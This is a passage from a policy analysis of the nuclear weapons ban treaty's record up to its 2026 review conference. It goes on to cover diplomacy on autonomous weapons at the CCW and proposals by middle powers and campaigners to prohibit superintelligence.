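An earlier article, *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* (Rendall 2007), turned this into a dilemma for the optimists. If deterrence does not prevent wars, relying on it is foolish. If it does, it gives people alive today a better chance of dying a natural death but leaves a later generation to live through the war.

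The passage of time alone doesn't establish the second half of the dilemma. Later generations also benefit if their grandparents avoid a conventional world war, and each generation enjoys the peace until it ends. Their complaint depends on nuclear war being much worse than the conventional wars avoided, either because it would kill far more people or do much longer-lasting damage. The lock-in argument therefore depends on the famine estimates almost as much as the break-even calculation does.

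It is also unclear whether people make this selfish calculation. In two surveys from 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime at nearly 50%. Anyone who believes that has strong selfish reasons to reject deterrence. Yet few Americans treat nuclear war as a leading political issue. When researchers asked people in the 1980s why they did not name it as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future. Many also thought they could do nothing about it. Rendall accepts that publics are not consciously gambling with their grandchildren's lives. Helplessness and procrastination seem to explain the public's attitude better than self-interest does, though self-interest may explain more about governments.

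If Rendall is even partly right, better evidence of harm to bystanders will have little effect on nuclear-armed states, because they already discount that harm. Evidence of harm to their own populations might have more effect. In the climate models, northern countries lose the most food after a large war, so Americans and Russians would starve even if the other side never fired back. But more fear may not help. Rendall cites a study in which Americans who saw a greater threat of nuclear attack more strongly favoured keeping nuclear weapons.

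### What would narrow the dispute

The estimated number of deaths is the easiest input to improve. The UN's scientific panel is due to report in 2027, and better measurements of how cities burn would help show whether a war between India and Pakistan threatens millions of people elsewhere or hundreds of millions. If most of the soot stayed low in the atmosphere, the case for deterrence would look much better.

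Historians could help estimate the probabilities. Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani archives would probably reveal more near misses and clarify known ones. They could also show what made leaders hold back in a crisis, which would be better evidence about the wars deterrence prevents than any chart of deaths. Forecasters could ask their experts how likely a great-power war would be in a disarmed world, and how likely such a world would be to rearm. Stephen Herzog's research group works on a related question. In *After Nuclear Deterrence*, Herzog (2026) asks when security could rest on something other than nuclear threats, and says that most nuclear-armed states hardly regard this as a legitimate question.

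The nuclear-armed governments could help clarify the dispute by answering Kmentt's question about how their planners count deaths in countries outside the war. If planners do not count these deaths, the dispute is about whose lives matter, and measurements of soot cannot settle it. Such measurements also cannot settle how much weight to give future generations, or whether a small chance of losing two billion people should count for more than its expected value.

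People would also disagree somewhat less if they compared today's arsenals with smaller ones, not only with none at all. Rendall argued in 2007 that a small arsenal should deter about as well as a large one, and that Russia and the United States should therefore make deep cuts. If 100 warheads deter an attack as well as 4,000 do, most of the famine risk brings no added deterrence. Defenders of larger arsenals worry that a small force might not survive a surprise attack, though this is less of a concern for submarines. On present evidence, it is much easier to show that the risks of the largest arsenals outweigh their benefits than to show the same for the last few dozen warheads.

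## What the treaty has changed so far

The estimates of soot and of the yearly risk of war are too uncertain to settle the argument over deterrence, but the ban's supporters also made predictions that people can already check. They expected the ban to attract members, embarrass nuclear-armed states and their allies, drive away investors and bring help to survivors. The treaty took effect nearly six years ago. Only 13 months later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and many European governments have relied more on nuclear deterrence since then, so nobody can say how the treaty would have done in calmer times.

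### Who has joined

When the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, it had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, allAfrica reports. The treaty fully binds only the parties, which make up fewer than two in five of the world's countries. The other 26 states only have to avoid defeating its purpose. Khalilur Rahman, the president of the UN General Assembly, counted both groups when he described the 101 states as a majority of the world's countries.

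Growth in the treaty's membership has slowed. The treaty had about 50 parties when it took effect and about 65 by the middle of 2022. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) welcomed new ratifications by Indonesia, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone and Solomon Islands. Kuramitsu counted 73 ratifications in spring 2025, and only two more states have ratified since. New signatures have nearly stopped too. In a preview of the treaty's first review conference, 川崎 (2026) gave a total of 100 countries in September, one fewer than in November.

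The three treaties ICAN took as models grew faster. Each held its first review conference five to six years after taking effect.

| Treaty | In force | First review conference | Parties by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmines | March 1999 | Late 2004 | More than 140 |
| Cluster munitions | August 2010 | September 2015 | More than 90 |
| Nuclear weapons | January 2021 | Late 2026 | 75 |

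Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) points out that none of the nine nuclear-armed states or the umbrella states has joined. The coalition always expected this, but it probably did not expect so many of the 122 states that voted for the text in 2017 to stay out. Switzerland voted yes, but its government has repeatedly decided not to join. Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia also voted yes and then did not sign. Ratifying the treaty is harder for a government than voting for the text, because ratification takes parliamentary time and may annoy Washington, Paris or Moscow.

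Most members are also states that were never likely to build or host nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan and Mongolia joined even though both lie between Russia and China, so membership is not limited to countries in safe places.

### Arsenals and doctrine

ICAN expected stigma to work slowly on the nuclear-armed states, but one would hope to see some change by now. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used estimates of nuclear warhead numbers.

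| Start of year | All warheads | Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14,935 | 4,150 | 270 |
| 2021 | 13,080 | 3,825 | 350 |
| 2025 | 12,241 | 3,912 | 600 |

The overall total fell because the United States and Russia were still dismantling retired warheads, as they had been since long before the ban. The number ready for use has barely changed since 2021, and China's arsenal has grown by more than two thirds. Rahman told the review conference that he expected the world total to start rising. ICAN itself estimates that the nine states spent about $100 billion on nuclear weapons in 2024, up from about $73 billion in 2020.

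Nuclear policy has moved the same way. Russia announced in 2023 that it was placing nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in November 2024 it widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. Britain said in 2025 that it would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the resumption of nuclear testing. Akira Kawasaki, a Japanese campaigner, is also worried about Japan. He writes that as the United States develops a new nuclear cruise missile, some people in Japan want to revise the policy that keeps nuclear weapons off Japanese territory.

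The Arms Control Association, though sympathetic to the treaty, gave the bluntest verdict. In its statement to the review conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use, sharing and testing, but said it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states". She asked members and campaigners to concentrate on a few demands, such as a freeze on the size of the major arsenals and new talks between Washington and Moscow. In effect, she was advising them to spend less effort on recruiting members and more on traditional arms control.

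Russia's war, China's expansion and doubts about American commitments explain nearly all of the build-up, so it would be unfair to blame the treaty. Arsenals might have grown just as fast without it, but there is no sign that it slowed their growth.

Supporters have one decent example of influence on the great powers, though only on what they say. In June 2022, at their first meeting in Vienna, the treaty's members adopted a declaration that described any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons as a violation of international law, according to Kobayashi (2022), in *TPNW meeting closes with adoption of declaration, 50-article action plan*. In November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, the United States and China, agreed that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is "inadmissible". ICAN saw its own influence in this. The timing fits, but China and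 India had reasons of their own to warn Russia, and Xi Jinping had said something similar to the German chancellor less than two weeks earlier. Within months of the G20 statement, Russia announced that it would move nuclear weapons to Belarus.

### Allies in the observer seats

Any state outside the treaty can observe its members' meetings without accepting any obligation, so observing was the easiest way for an allied government to respond to pressure at home. Four NATO members (Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway) observed the 2022 meeting in Vienna, as did Finland and Sweden, which had just applied to join NATO. The Netherlands stopped observing in 2023, and by March 2025 Albania was the only NATO member observing.

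The total number of observer states was 34 in 2022, 35 in 2023 and 31 in 2025, and then rose to a record 46 at the review conference, according to 洞口. The total is a poor measure of allied governments' participation, because states that have signed but not yet ratified the treaty also attend as observers, and there are 26 of those. Japan stayed away again, as did Norway.

Australia has been steadier than the European allies. It voted against the treaty at the UN every year until 2022, when a new Labor government began to abstain, and it has sent observers to the members' meetings. Labor's platform commits the party to signing the treaty in government, with conditions, but after more than four years in office it had not signed. Australia sent the deputy speaker of the lower house, rather than a minister, to the 2026 conference.

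Germany has moved away from the treaty. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised in its founding agreement to observe the first meeting of the treaty's members, but its successor has shown little interest. The lawyers' organisation IALANA (2026) reports that after Germany's statement to the 2026 NPT conference, ICAN's German branch complained that the government was managing the status quo and offered no new disarmament initiative.

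The treaty caused this effect, since without it there would have been no meetings to attend and no argument in the Bundestag about attending them. But the effect was easy to reverse. In all the European cases, governments attended when doing so had few downsides and stopped when they felt they needed to show unity with Washington.

### How solid public support is

Voters were supposed to supply part of the pressure on allied governments. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog tested this with two surveys before the treaty took effect. Of the 1,333 people they surveyed in Japan, about 75% wanted the country to join, 17.7% were against and 7.3% were undecided. A majority of every demographic group favored joining.

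The survey also included an experiment. The researchers showed some respondents, chosen at random, either arguments against the treaty or information meant to create social pressure against it, then compared their answers with those of a control group. Neither approach turned a majority against joining, so the Japanese government's position is unpopular even among people who have just heard a case for it.

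Americans were easier to persuade. The researchers surveyed 1,219 people in the United States and again found broad support at the start. Some respondents read the US government's own objections to the treaty, and others learned how particular social groups felt about it. Both kinds of message reduced support, and the official objections reduced it most. With only a few hundred people in each group, the survey could not reliably detect differences smaller than about eight percentage points, so the ranking of the messages is less certain than the finding that the official objections reduced support.

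Respondents in an experiment read one side's message once, whereas a real debate about joining would last for months and include campaigners' replies and warnings from allies. Michal Onderco and colleagues found that Dutch people were much keener on joining together with NATO allies or nuclear-armed states than on joining alone. This matters because an ally that joined today would be the first and only one to do so.

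In late 2020 ICAN commissioned polls in six NATO countries and reported majorities for joining the treaty, from about three quarters in Belgium to nearly nine in ten in Spain. Most newer European polls are about the weapons rather than the treaty, and they suggest that the war in Ukraine changed many minds. In June 2022 a poll for the German broadcaster ARD found that 52% of respondents wanted American nuclear weapons to stay in Germany and 39% wanted them removed. A year earlier, 57% in another survey had wanted them removed. Onderco and two colleagues compared surveys from before and after the invasion and found that Germans and Dutch people had become more favourable to nuclear deterrence, though they were still very reluctant to see the weapons used.

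Support for deterrence has limits. In a Forsa poll from March 2025, 64% of Germans opposed Germany getting its own nuclear weapons and 31% were in favour. The same person can easily believe that nobody should use nuclear weapons, that the world should ban them, that Germany should not build any, and that the American ones should stay until Russia is less of a threat. A campaigner for the ban and a defence minister defending NATO's policy can both count that person as a supporter.

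The treaty has had plenty of public support, but people have rarely based their votes on the issue. Japanese governments have refused to join for nine years without losing office over their refusal.

### Banks and pension funds

ICAN also hoped that investors would avoid companies that make nuclear weapons, as many had done with makers of cluster munitions. The best example is ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, which announced in January 2018, six months after the UN adopted the treaty, that it would sell its holdings in producers of nuclear weapons. ABP explained that changes in society, including internationally, meant that such weapons no longer fitted its policy.

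ICAN and PAX counted 338 financial institutions with significant investments in the main nuclear weapons producers in a 2021 report, and 260 in a 2025 report. The remaining investors still held shares and bonds worth about half a trillion dollars. Several large exclusions are also much older than the treaty. Norway's oil fund, for example, began selling its holdings in such companies in the 2000s, when few people were pursuing a ban.

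Since 2022, however, European governments have wanted more private money for defence, and some fund managers have changed their rules to allow it. In 2025 Allianz Global Investors, part of the German insurance group, decided that some of its sustainable funds could again invest in companies that do nuclear weapons work for the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. The company relied on the NPT's distinction between those five and all other states, which the ban treaty was supposed to discredit.

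Divestment would have limited power even if it spread. Textron could give up cluster munitions because they were a small product with few customers. Northrop Grumman is building the next American land-based nuclear missile under a programme that the Pentagon estimated in 2024 would cost about $141 billion. The government pays for the work as it proceeds, so the company does not need money from a Dutch pension fund. Divestment does not appear to have delayed any nuclear weapons programme.

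### Help for people harmed by tests

Many countries that have not joined the treaty have supported its promises to survivors. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, both former test sites, led the members' work on these promises and took the subject to the General Assembly in 2023. Many of the American allies that reject the treaty voted for their first resolution, and only France, Russia, Britain and North Korea voted against it. A later resolution led to a one-day international meeting in New York on 1 September 2026 (transcript in United Nations, 2026).

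Mary Dickson, who grew up in Utah during the atmospheric tests in neighbouring Nevada, described her thyroid cancer and the death of her sister at 46. The sisters had counted 54 people in their childhood neighbourhood who had cancer or another serious illness, were infertile, or had children with leukaemia or birth defects. Such a list can't show which illnesses came from fallout, and compensation schemes have the same difficulty with individual claims. Dickson complained that the American scheme of 1990 had dealt with this by paying only for certain cancers in certain areas. A young woman from Kiritimati, an island in Kiribati where Britain and the United States tested, asked both countries for access to their historical records and scientific data. Access would cost far less than compensation and would help doctors work out who was exposed.

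Two nuclear-armed states have recently done more for people harmed by their own nuclear programmes. In July 2025, the US Congress widened its compensation scheme to cover more places, including New Mexico, the site of the first atomic test. In the week of the review conference, ICAN reported that the French National Assembly had voted to expand support for people affected by French tests in Algeria and French Polynesia. The US had passed its compensation law in 1990 and France in 2010, long before the ban treaty, and local campaigners had spent years trying to improve both laws. The treaty may have given those campaigners a better platform, but it was probably not the main cause of either decision.

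The treaty's influence is easier to see at the UN. The last draft of the failed 2026 NPT conference was the first to refer to the humanitarian and environmental effects of nuclear testing, according to IPS (2026), although delegates seldom acknowledged the ban treaty. States can also pursue the same goals at the UN without joining the treaty. The Marshall Islands, which has not joined, obtained four years of work on its nuclear legacy from the UN human rights office through a separate Human Rights Council mandate.

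Funding is a weaker point. The members have discussed an international trust fund for several years. At their March 2025 meeting they took a decision on it, as Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW Meeting of States Parties sets out the next phase of work* (2025) records, and asked for a report by the end of July 2026. A draft outline existed by September. But no member has carried out nuclear tests and few are large aid donors, so most of the money would have to come from non-members or from members with modest budgets.

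### The review conference of 2026

The conference met at UN headquarters from 30 November to 4 December with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa as president. He told delegates it "defies credibility" that states could keep the weapons for ever and never use them, even by accident. Setsuko Thurlow, now in her nineties, spoke about her sister and her four-year-old nephew, who both died after the bombing of Hiroshima.

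The members agreed by consensus on a political declaration and nine decisions, according to Arete News. They attacked deterrence as a fallacy and called the treaty an indispensable part of the world's disarmament system, in reply to the nuclear-weapon states' claim that it undermines the NPT. They also expressed alarm at talk that makes proliferation seem normal and at plans to deploy new kinds of nuclear weapon. But *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* quotes a promise of "dialogue with states both party and not party to the treaty". Consensus was not very hard to reach because every government that relies on nuclear weapons was outside the treaty, whereas the NPT conference in the spring failed partly because the opponents took part.

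The members created a framework to help survivors by matching affected countries and communities with those willing to assist them. They put off the trust fund until a committee has studied how to set it up, run it and pay for it. They will not meet again until late 2028, under Indonesia's presidency. People who were children during the atmospheric tests of the 1950s are now in their seventies or eighties, so if help is slow to start, many of them will not live to receive it.

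Members have also worked on how to verify that a nuclear-armed state has disarmed. The treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) requires any state that is giving up its weapons to report its progress to every meeting. No state has ever had to make such a report, so the members are designing a procedure that currently applies to no one, though it may be useful later.

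The scientific advisers have had more effect. At their first meeting, the treaty's members set up a Scientific Advisory Group as part of a 50-point action plan. In 2023 the group recommended a study of nuclear war, which the UN's scientific panel is now carrying out with the approval of Germany, Japan and other allies. This is probably the clearest case of the treaty's institutions causing something that governments outside it accepted.

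The conference also showed a disagreement about strategy. Melissa Parke, ICAN's executive director, said there was "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability". But the members' declaration asked for human control over nuclear decisions, and Austria and Mexico held an event with ICAN on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems. Flatoff wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to begin technical talks on that subject and report on them regularly.

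### When frightened states want a banned weapon back

The landmine and cluster munitions bans influenced some states that never joined, but some members have recently withdrawn.

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the cluster munitions treaty, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave it. That month the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the landmine treaty, and on 1 April Finland's government announced a plan to do the same. All five countries gave formal notice that summer. After the required six months, the Baltic states were out by the end of December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

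Finland is the most troubling example for supporters of the nuclear ban. It joined the Mine Ban Treaty only in 2012, partly because of diplomatic pressure, and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. The stigma had worked as campaigners hoped, even on a state with a long Russian border and an army that wanted to keep its mines. In 2025, the Finnish parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave the treaty. The United States also reversed part of its mine policy in November 2024, when it approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

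This does not look like a collapse, for two reasons. More than 150 states remain in the landmine treaty, including most of those where mines have injured the most civilians. The five that left did so openly, with notice, and promised to use mines responsibly, a promise they would hardly have made if they no longer felt any stigma.

No state has left the nuclear ban, but the states most likely to leave never joined, and the members have not yet faced a threat like the one that led Finland to leave the landmine ban. Kazakhstan staying in through a serious crisis with Russia would be much better evidence of commitment than another dozen ratifications from the Caribbean and the Pacific.

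### A slow stigma or a failed one?

Supporters say that six years is far too short a time to judge the treaty. Governments banned the use of poison gas in 1925 but did not ban its possession until 1993, and the United States finished destroying its declared stock only in 2023. Campaigns against weapons can look hopeless shortly before they succeed. In November 1983 American cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common despite years of protest. Four years later Washington and Moscow agreed to scrap that whole class of missile, and by 1991 the base had none left. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the protesters and how much to Gorbachev, but when he wanted to disarm, a Western public was ready for it. Supporters see the ban treaty as preparation for the next such opportunity.

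The poison gas example is less helpful than it looks, because several great powers joined that agreement early. France, Italy, the Soviet Union, Germany and Britain had ratified the 1925 protocol by 1930, though some reserved the right to retaliate. No nuclear-armed state has even signed the ban treaty.

Those who think the stigma has already failed argue that it should work first on democratic allies with sympathetic voters and no nuclear weapons of their own. Some of those governments moved slightly toward the treaty, as Norway did by sending observers to its meetings, but they retreated as soon as they were afraid. A leader in a crisis would be more afraid still, so the stigma would be even less likely to restrain that leader. Some investors have also reversed course, and talk of European deterrents has become more respectable since 2022. If the treaty cannot keep allies attending as observers,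 it is hard to see how it would persuade nuclear-armed states to disarm.

The record so far is consistent with both sides' views, since a slow process and a failed one look much the same in the early years. They disagree most about what to expect when fear subsides. If Russia's war ends in a stable peace and stigma has been building in the meantime, the allies should return as observers and go further than they did in 2022, and one might join the treaty. If they stay away even then, the war was never the real obstacle.

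A politically difficult decision would also be informative. Iceland has no army and hosts no nuclear weapons, so it could probably join with less disruption than any other NATO member. It would be far stronger evidence if Belgium or the Netherlands sent back the American bombs, particularly if ministers gave the treaty as a reason and the United States objected. Conversely, if Japan let in American nuclear weapons and its government suffered no political damage at home, that would suggest that the stigma against these weapons is weakening in the country where it has been strongest.

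Supporters could make their claim easier to judge by saying how long the stigma should take to work. France and China joined the NPT 22 years after it took effect, and the same interval for the ban would end in 2043. If no umbrella state has joined by then, even though relations between the great powers have improved at least once, it will be hard to argue that the stigma only needs more time.

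## What smaller states and campaigners have tried on AI

Some of the people who won the nuclear ban have since turned to AI. Alexander Kmentt heads arms control at the Austrian foreign ministry, which has led much of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons. Beatrice Fihn, who accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on ICAN's behalf, founded Lex International, a legal advocacy group that campaigns for limits on these weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and now vote on them every year. But proposals to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields) still come almost entirely from campaigners, scientists and individual politicians.

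### Austria and the campaign on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself. One example is a drone that recognises a truck through its camera and dives at it without a pilot approving the strike. Critics fear that such weapons will mistake civilians for soldiers and that nobody will answer for the mistake. UN members have also warned of an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of these weapons to armed groups, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a release from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition. Most of these concerns are about civilians and peace between states, and far fewer are about human survival.

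UN human rights experts and campaign groups were the first to warn about autonomous weapons, according to SIPRI (2025). Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members can add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Any of its 128 parties can block a decision, and they last adopted a protocol in 2003.

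Austria used the same method on autonomous weapons as it had on nuclear weapons. In April 2024 it held a conference in Vienna that 144 states attended, the largest meeting on the subject outside the UN, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*. Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* reports that the Austrian hosts described an "Oppenheimer moment" for this generation and promised to work for a legal instrument. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, reports that the participants reached no conclusion on how to regulate the weapons.

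Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want something more modest than the nuclear ban. It would prohibit weapons that can't be used lawfully or are ethically unacceptable, and regulate the rest. Kmentt told Bloomberg that classic arms control is poorly suited to autonomous weapons because they combine several technologies that also have civilian uses. Cameras, chips and software can guide delivery drones as well as bombs.

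Austria also took the issue to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly's disarmament committee has voted on a resolution on it every autumn since 2023.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | What states asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal talks in New York |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | A finished draft from Geneva, with a view to negotiations |
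| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations in Geneva on "an instrument" |

The majority has barely changed while the requests have become more demanding. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the last two. In October 2026, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel joined it in voting no (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

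The figure of 163 overstates support for a treaty, since "an instrument" could be a set of voluntary guidelines. About 130 countries have said at some point that they want binding rules. By the summer of 2026, just over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate from the current draft, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

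### Geneva, November 2026

A group of government experts with a Dutch chair produced the draft, and the group's mandate ended in 2026. At its last session, in September, Russia and the United States insisted on cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the deletions, which include references to ethics, to how companies design the weapons, and to whether a system is predictable and its decisions explainable. The group also narrowed the text from international law to humanitarian law alone, which leaves out human rights law. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a good enough starting point.

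In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on AI weapons in 2027, to end with a draft protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, notes that they did not list any specific prohibitions. Four of the seven (Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico) had also helped lead the 2016 resolution that started the nuclear ban negotiations. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then offered a slower timetable that ended in 2028.

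The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia objected to the agenda that day. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to continue informally, as Stanciuc (2026) reports from other outlets' coverage in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The wording then became weaker with almost every draft, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

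| When | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mostly specifies existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
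| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version before dawn. The experts are to report in 2028, and the instrument may be binding or optional. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations, so no compromise that kept the word "negotiate" could have succeeded that night.

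Løvold works for Lex International and plainly wanted a treaty, but the Associated Press describes the same outcome in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and conceded that the glass was half full or half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed it as a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Fihn said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years."

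The great powers gave different answers. Russia refused outright. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines, but diplomats told the Guardian that its delegates, unlike the Russians, were looking for wording everyone could accept. China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to have one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. This may commit China to little, because it has long limited the weapons it would ban to systems that nobody can stop once they are running, and few armies would want those.

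Some of Washington's allies also resisted binding rules, including Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. France and Germany had said in 2025 that the draft was ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. At the conference, France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts, while Germany wanted an "international instrument" but didn't specify whether it would be binding. All these governments face armies that are quickly buying autonomous systems, and several have large drone or missile industries.

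### Staying with consensus or moving to a vote

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states wanting a treaty gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The experts' mandate was expiring, so a failure to agree could have ended the Geneva talks. But failure would also have given the majority a clear reason to take the issue to another forum, as the nuclear coalition did in 2016. With a new mandate, any government that prefers to wait can cite the ongoing talks as a reason to do so.

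If the majority stays in Geneva, it keeps Russia, the United States and most other military powers in the talks. The talks may still produce a protocol that these states accept, which would restrain the armies that matter most. But Russia or the United States can block the text in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Meanwhile the weapons are spreading. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing paper from the Finnish institute FIIA, describes the war in Ukraine as a testing laboratory in which human oversight of some weapons is decreasing. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

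The majority could move negotiations out of Geneva in several ways. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended one that the convention itself provides. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. By August, the states that had declared themselves ready to negotiate included 66 parties to the convention, one more than needed for a majority.

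However, those 66 states offered to negotiate with everyone's agreement, and some of them would not want to override the United States. Article 8 says that the conference adopts protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and governments adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore argue that it still had a veto over adopting any protocol.

Supporters could instead ask the General Assembly to convene a conference that decides by vote, or negotiate outside the UN, as Norway and its partners did on cluster munitions. Uppsala University (2026) favours the second route, with a deadline, voting and participation by campaigners. It accepts that the treaty would not bind the largest military powers at first, but expects the rules to damage the reputation of states that break them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions and nuclear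 treaties, says that states can negotiate such a treaty in 15 months.

Opponents clearly think the choice of forum matters. When the UN General Assembly agreed in December 2024 to hold talks in New York, they limited the talks to two days, according to Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*. Britain later led a joint statement in New York praising the Geneva talks, which Article 36 read as an attempt to stop the subject from moving.

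Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warns against treating everything short of a ban as failure, since states may agree on more than the treaty debate suggests. The two courses are also partly compatible, because Austria and its partners could spend 2027 in Geneva working out what human control of a weapon requires, then take the result to a vote elsewhere if Russia blocks it. They would need to announce this plan early, since their threat to leave is only useful if the other side knows about it before the deadline.

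### A plan for middle powers to stop superintelligence

Nobody has convened a comparable conference on superintelligence. The most detailed plan for states outside the great powers is *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, and two others. They say superintelligence could cause human extinction, give one actor permanent control of the world, or provoke a war between great powers that fear losing the race.

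Middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic or economic weight that are not great powers, cannot win such a race, and none of them can make the United States or China stop. Amadori and his colleagues expect many to settle for a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country sides with one superpower and hopes that it will respect the country's independence after it wins. The bet fails if the winner does not respect that independence, or if it loses control of its own AI, in which case being an ally would not help.

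They propose that middle powers agree to prevent anyone, including a superpower, from developing superintelligence. Members would accept a separate system of verification and put pressure on outsiders to join it:

- Members would stop selling AI chips, related equipment and software to outsiders, and would restrict imports of outsiders' AI services.
- If an outsider went on to more dangerous research, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut off all economic ties.
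- In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right to use force in self-defence.

The agreement would define in advance which research triggers which penalty, so outsiders would know what to expect. All members would impose the penalties together, which would make it hard to retaliate against a single country. Amadori and his colleagues hope that membership would become more attractive as the group grew. Eventually one superpower might join to put the other at a disadvantage, and the last one outside would be isolated. They think this has to happen early, because a government that believed it was close to winning would put up with almost any embargo.

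These obligations would apply only once the members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. A government could therefore sign early without facing American or Chinese retaliation alone. The population condition is harder for rich countries to meet. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together produce over a quarter of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. The European Union and India would just about meet both conditions by themselves. So the plan depends heavily on India, or many other developing countries, agreeing to cut themselves off from American and Chinese AI.

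The claim to self-defence is the most radical part. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers accept it when an attack is about to happen. Training an AI model is far from either. If the outsider were the United States or China, members would also be threatening force against a nuclear-armed state, and could start the kind of war they wanted to prevent. If it were the United States, Japan and most of NATO would be threatening the country whose weapons protect them.

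In terms of securitization theory, this plan is a much fuller security claim than the nuclear ban, whose members ask only for ordinary legal measures. Amadori and his colleagues ask for economic isolation and, in the extreme case, force. No government has adopted the plan, so they do not yet have an audience with the power to authorize these measures.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (June 2026) makes a milder case, asking the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement. Members would respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence, and he does not mention force. He thinks inspectors could enforce the agreement because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and because large data centres are visible by satellite. He also warns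 that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make such monitoring impossible within a few years.

He admits that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation", and describes two measures the American government has taken instead. After Anthropic held back a model with dangerous hacking abilities, the Trump administration arranged voluntary reviews of new models before their release. It then used export controls to bar foreigners from a weaker version of the model. Both measures protect the United States from a dangerous technology and keep its benefits at home, as one would expect of a government that regards AI as a national asset.

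### The call for Britain to go first

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who spent much of his career on nuclear disarmament, has asked the government to prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain first, and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He made the proposal in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for RUSI that he wrote as he retired from the House of Lords.

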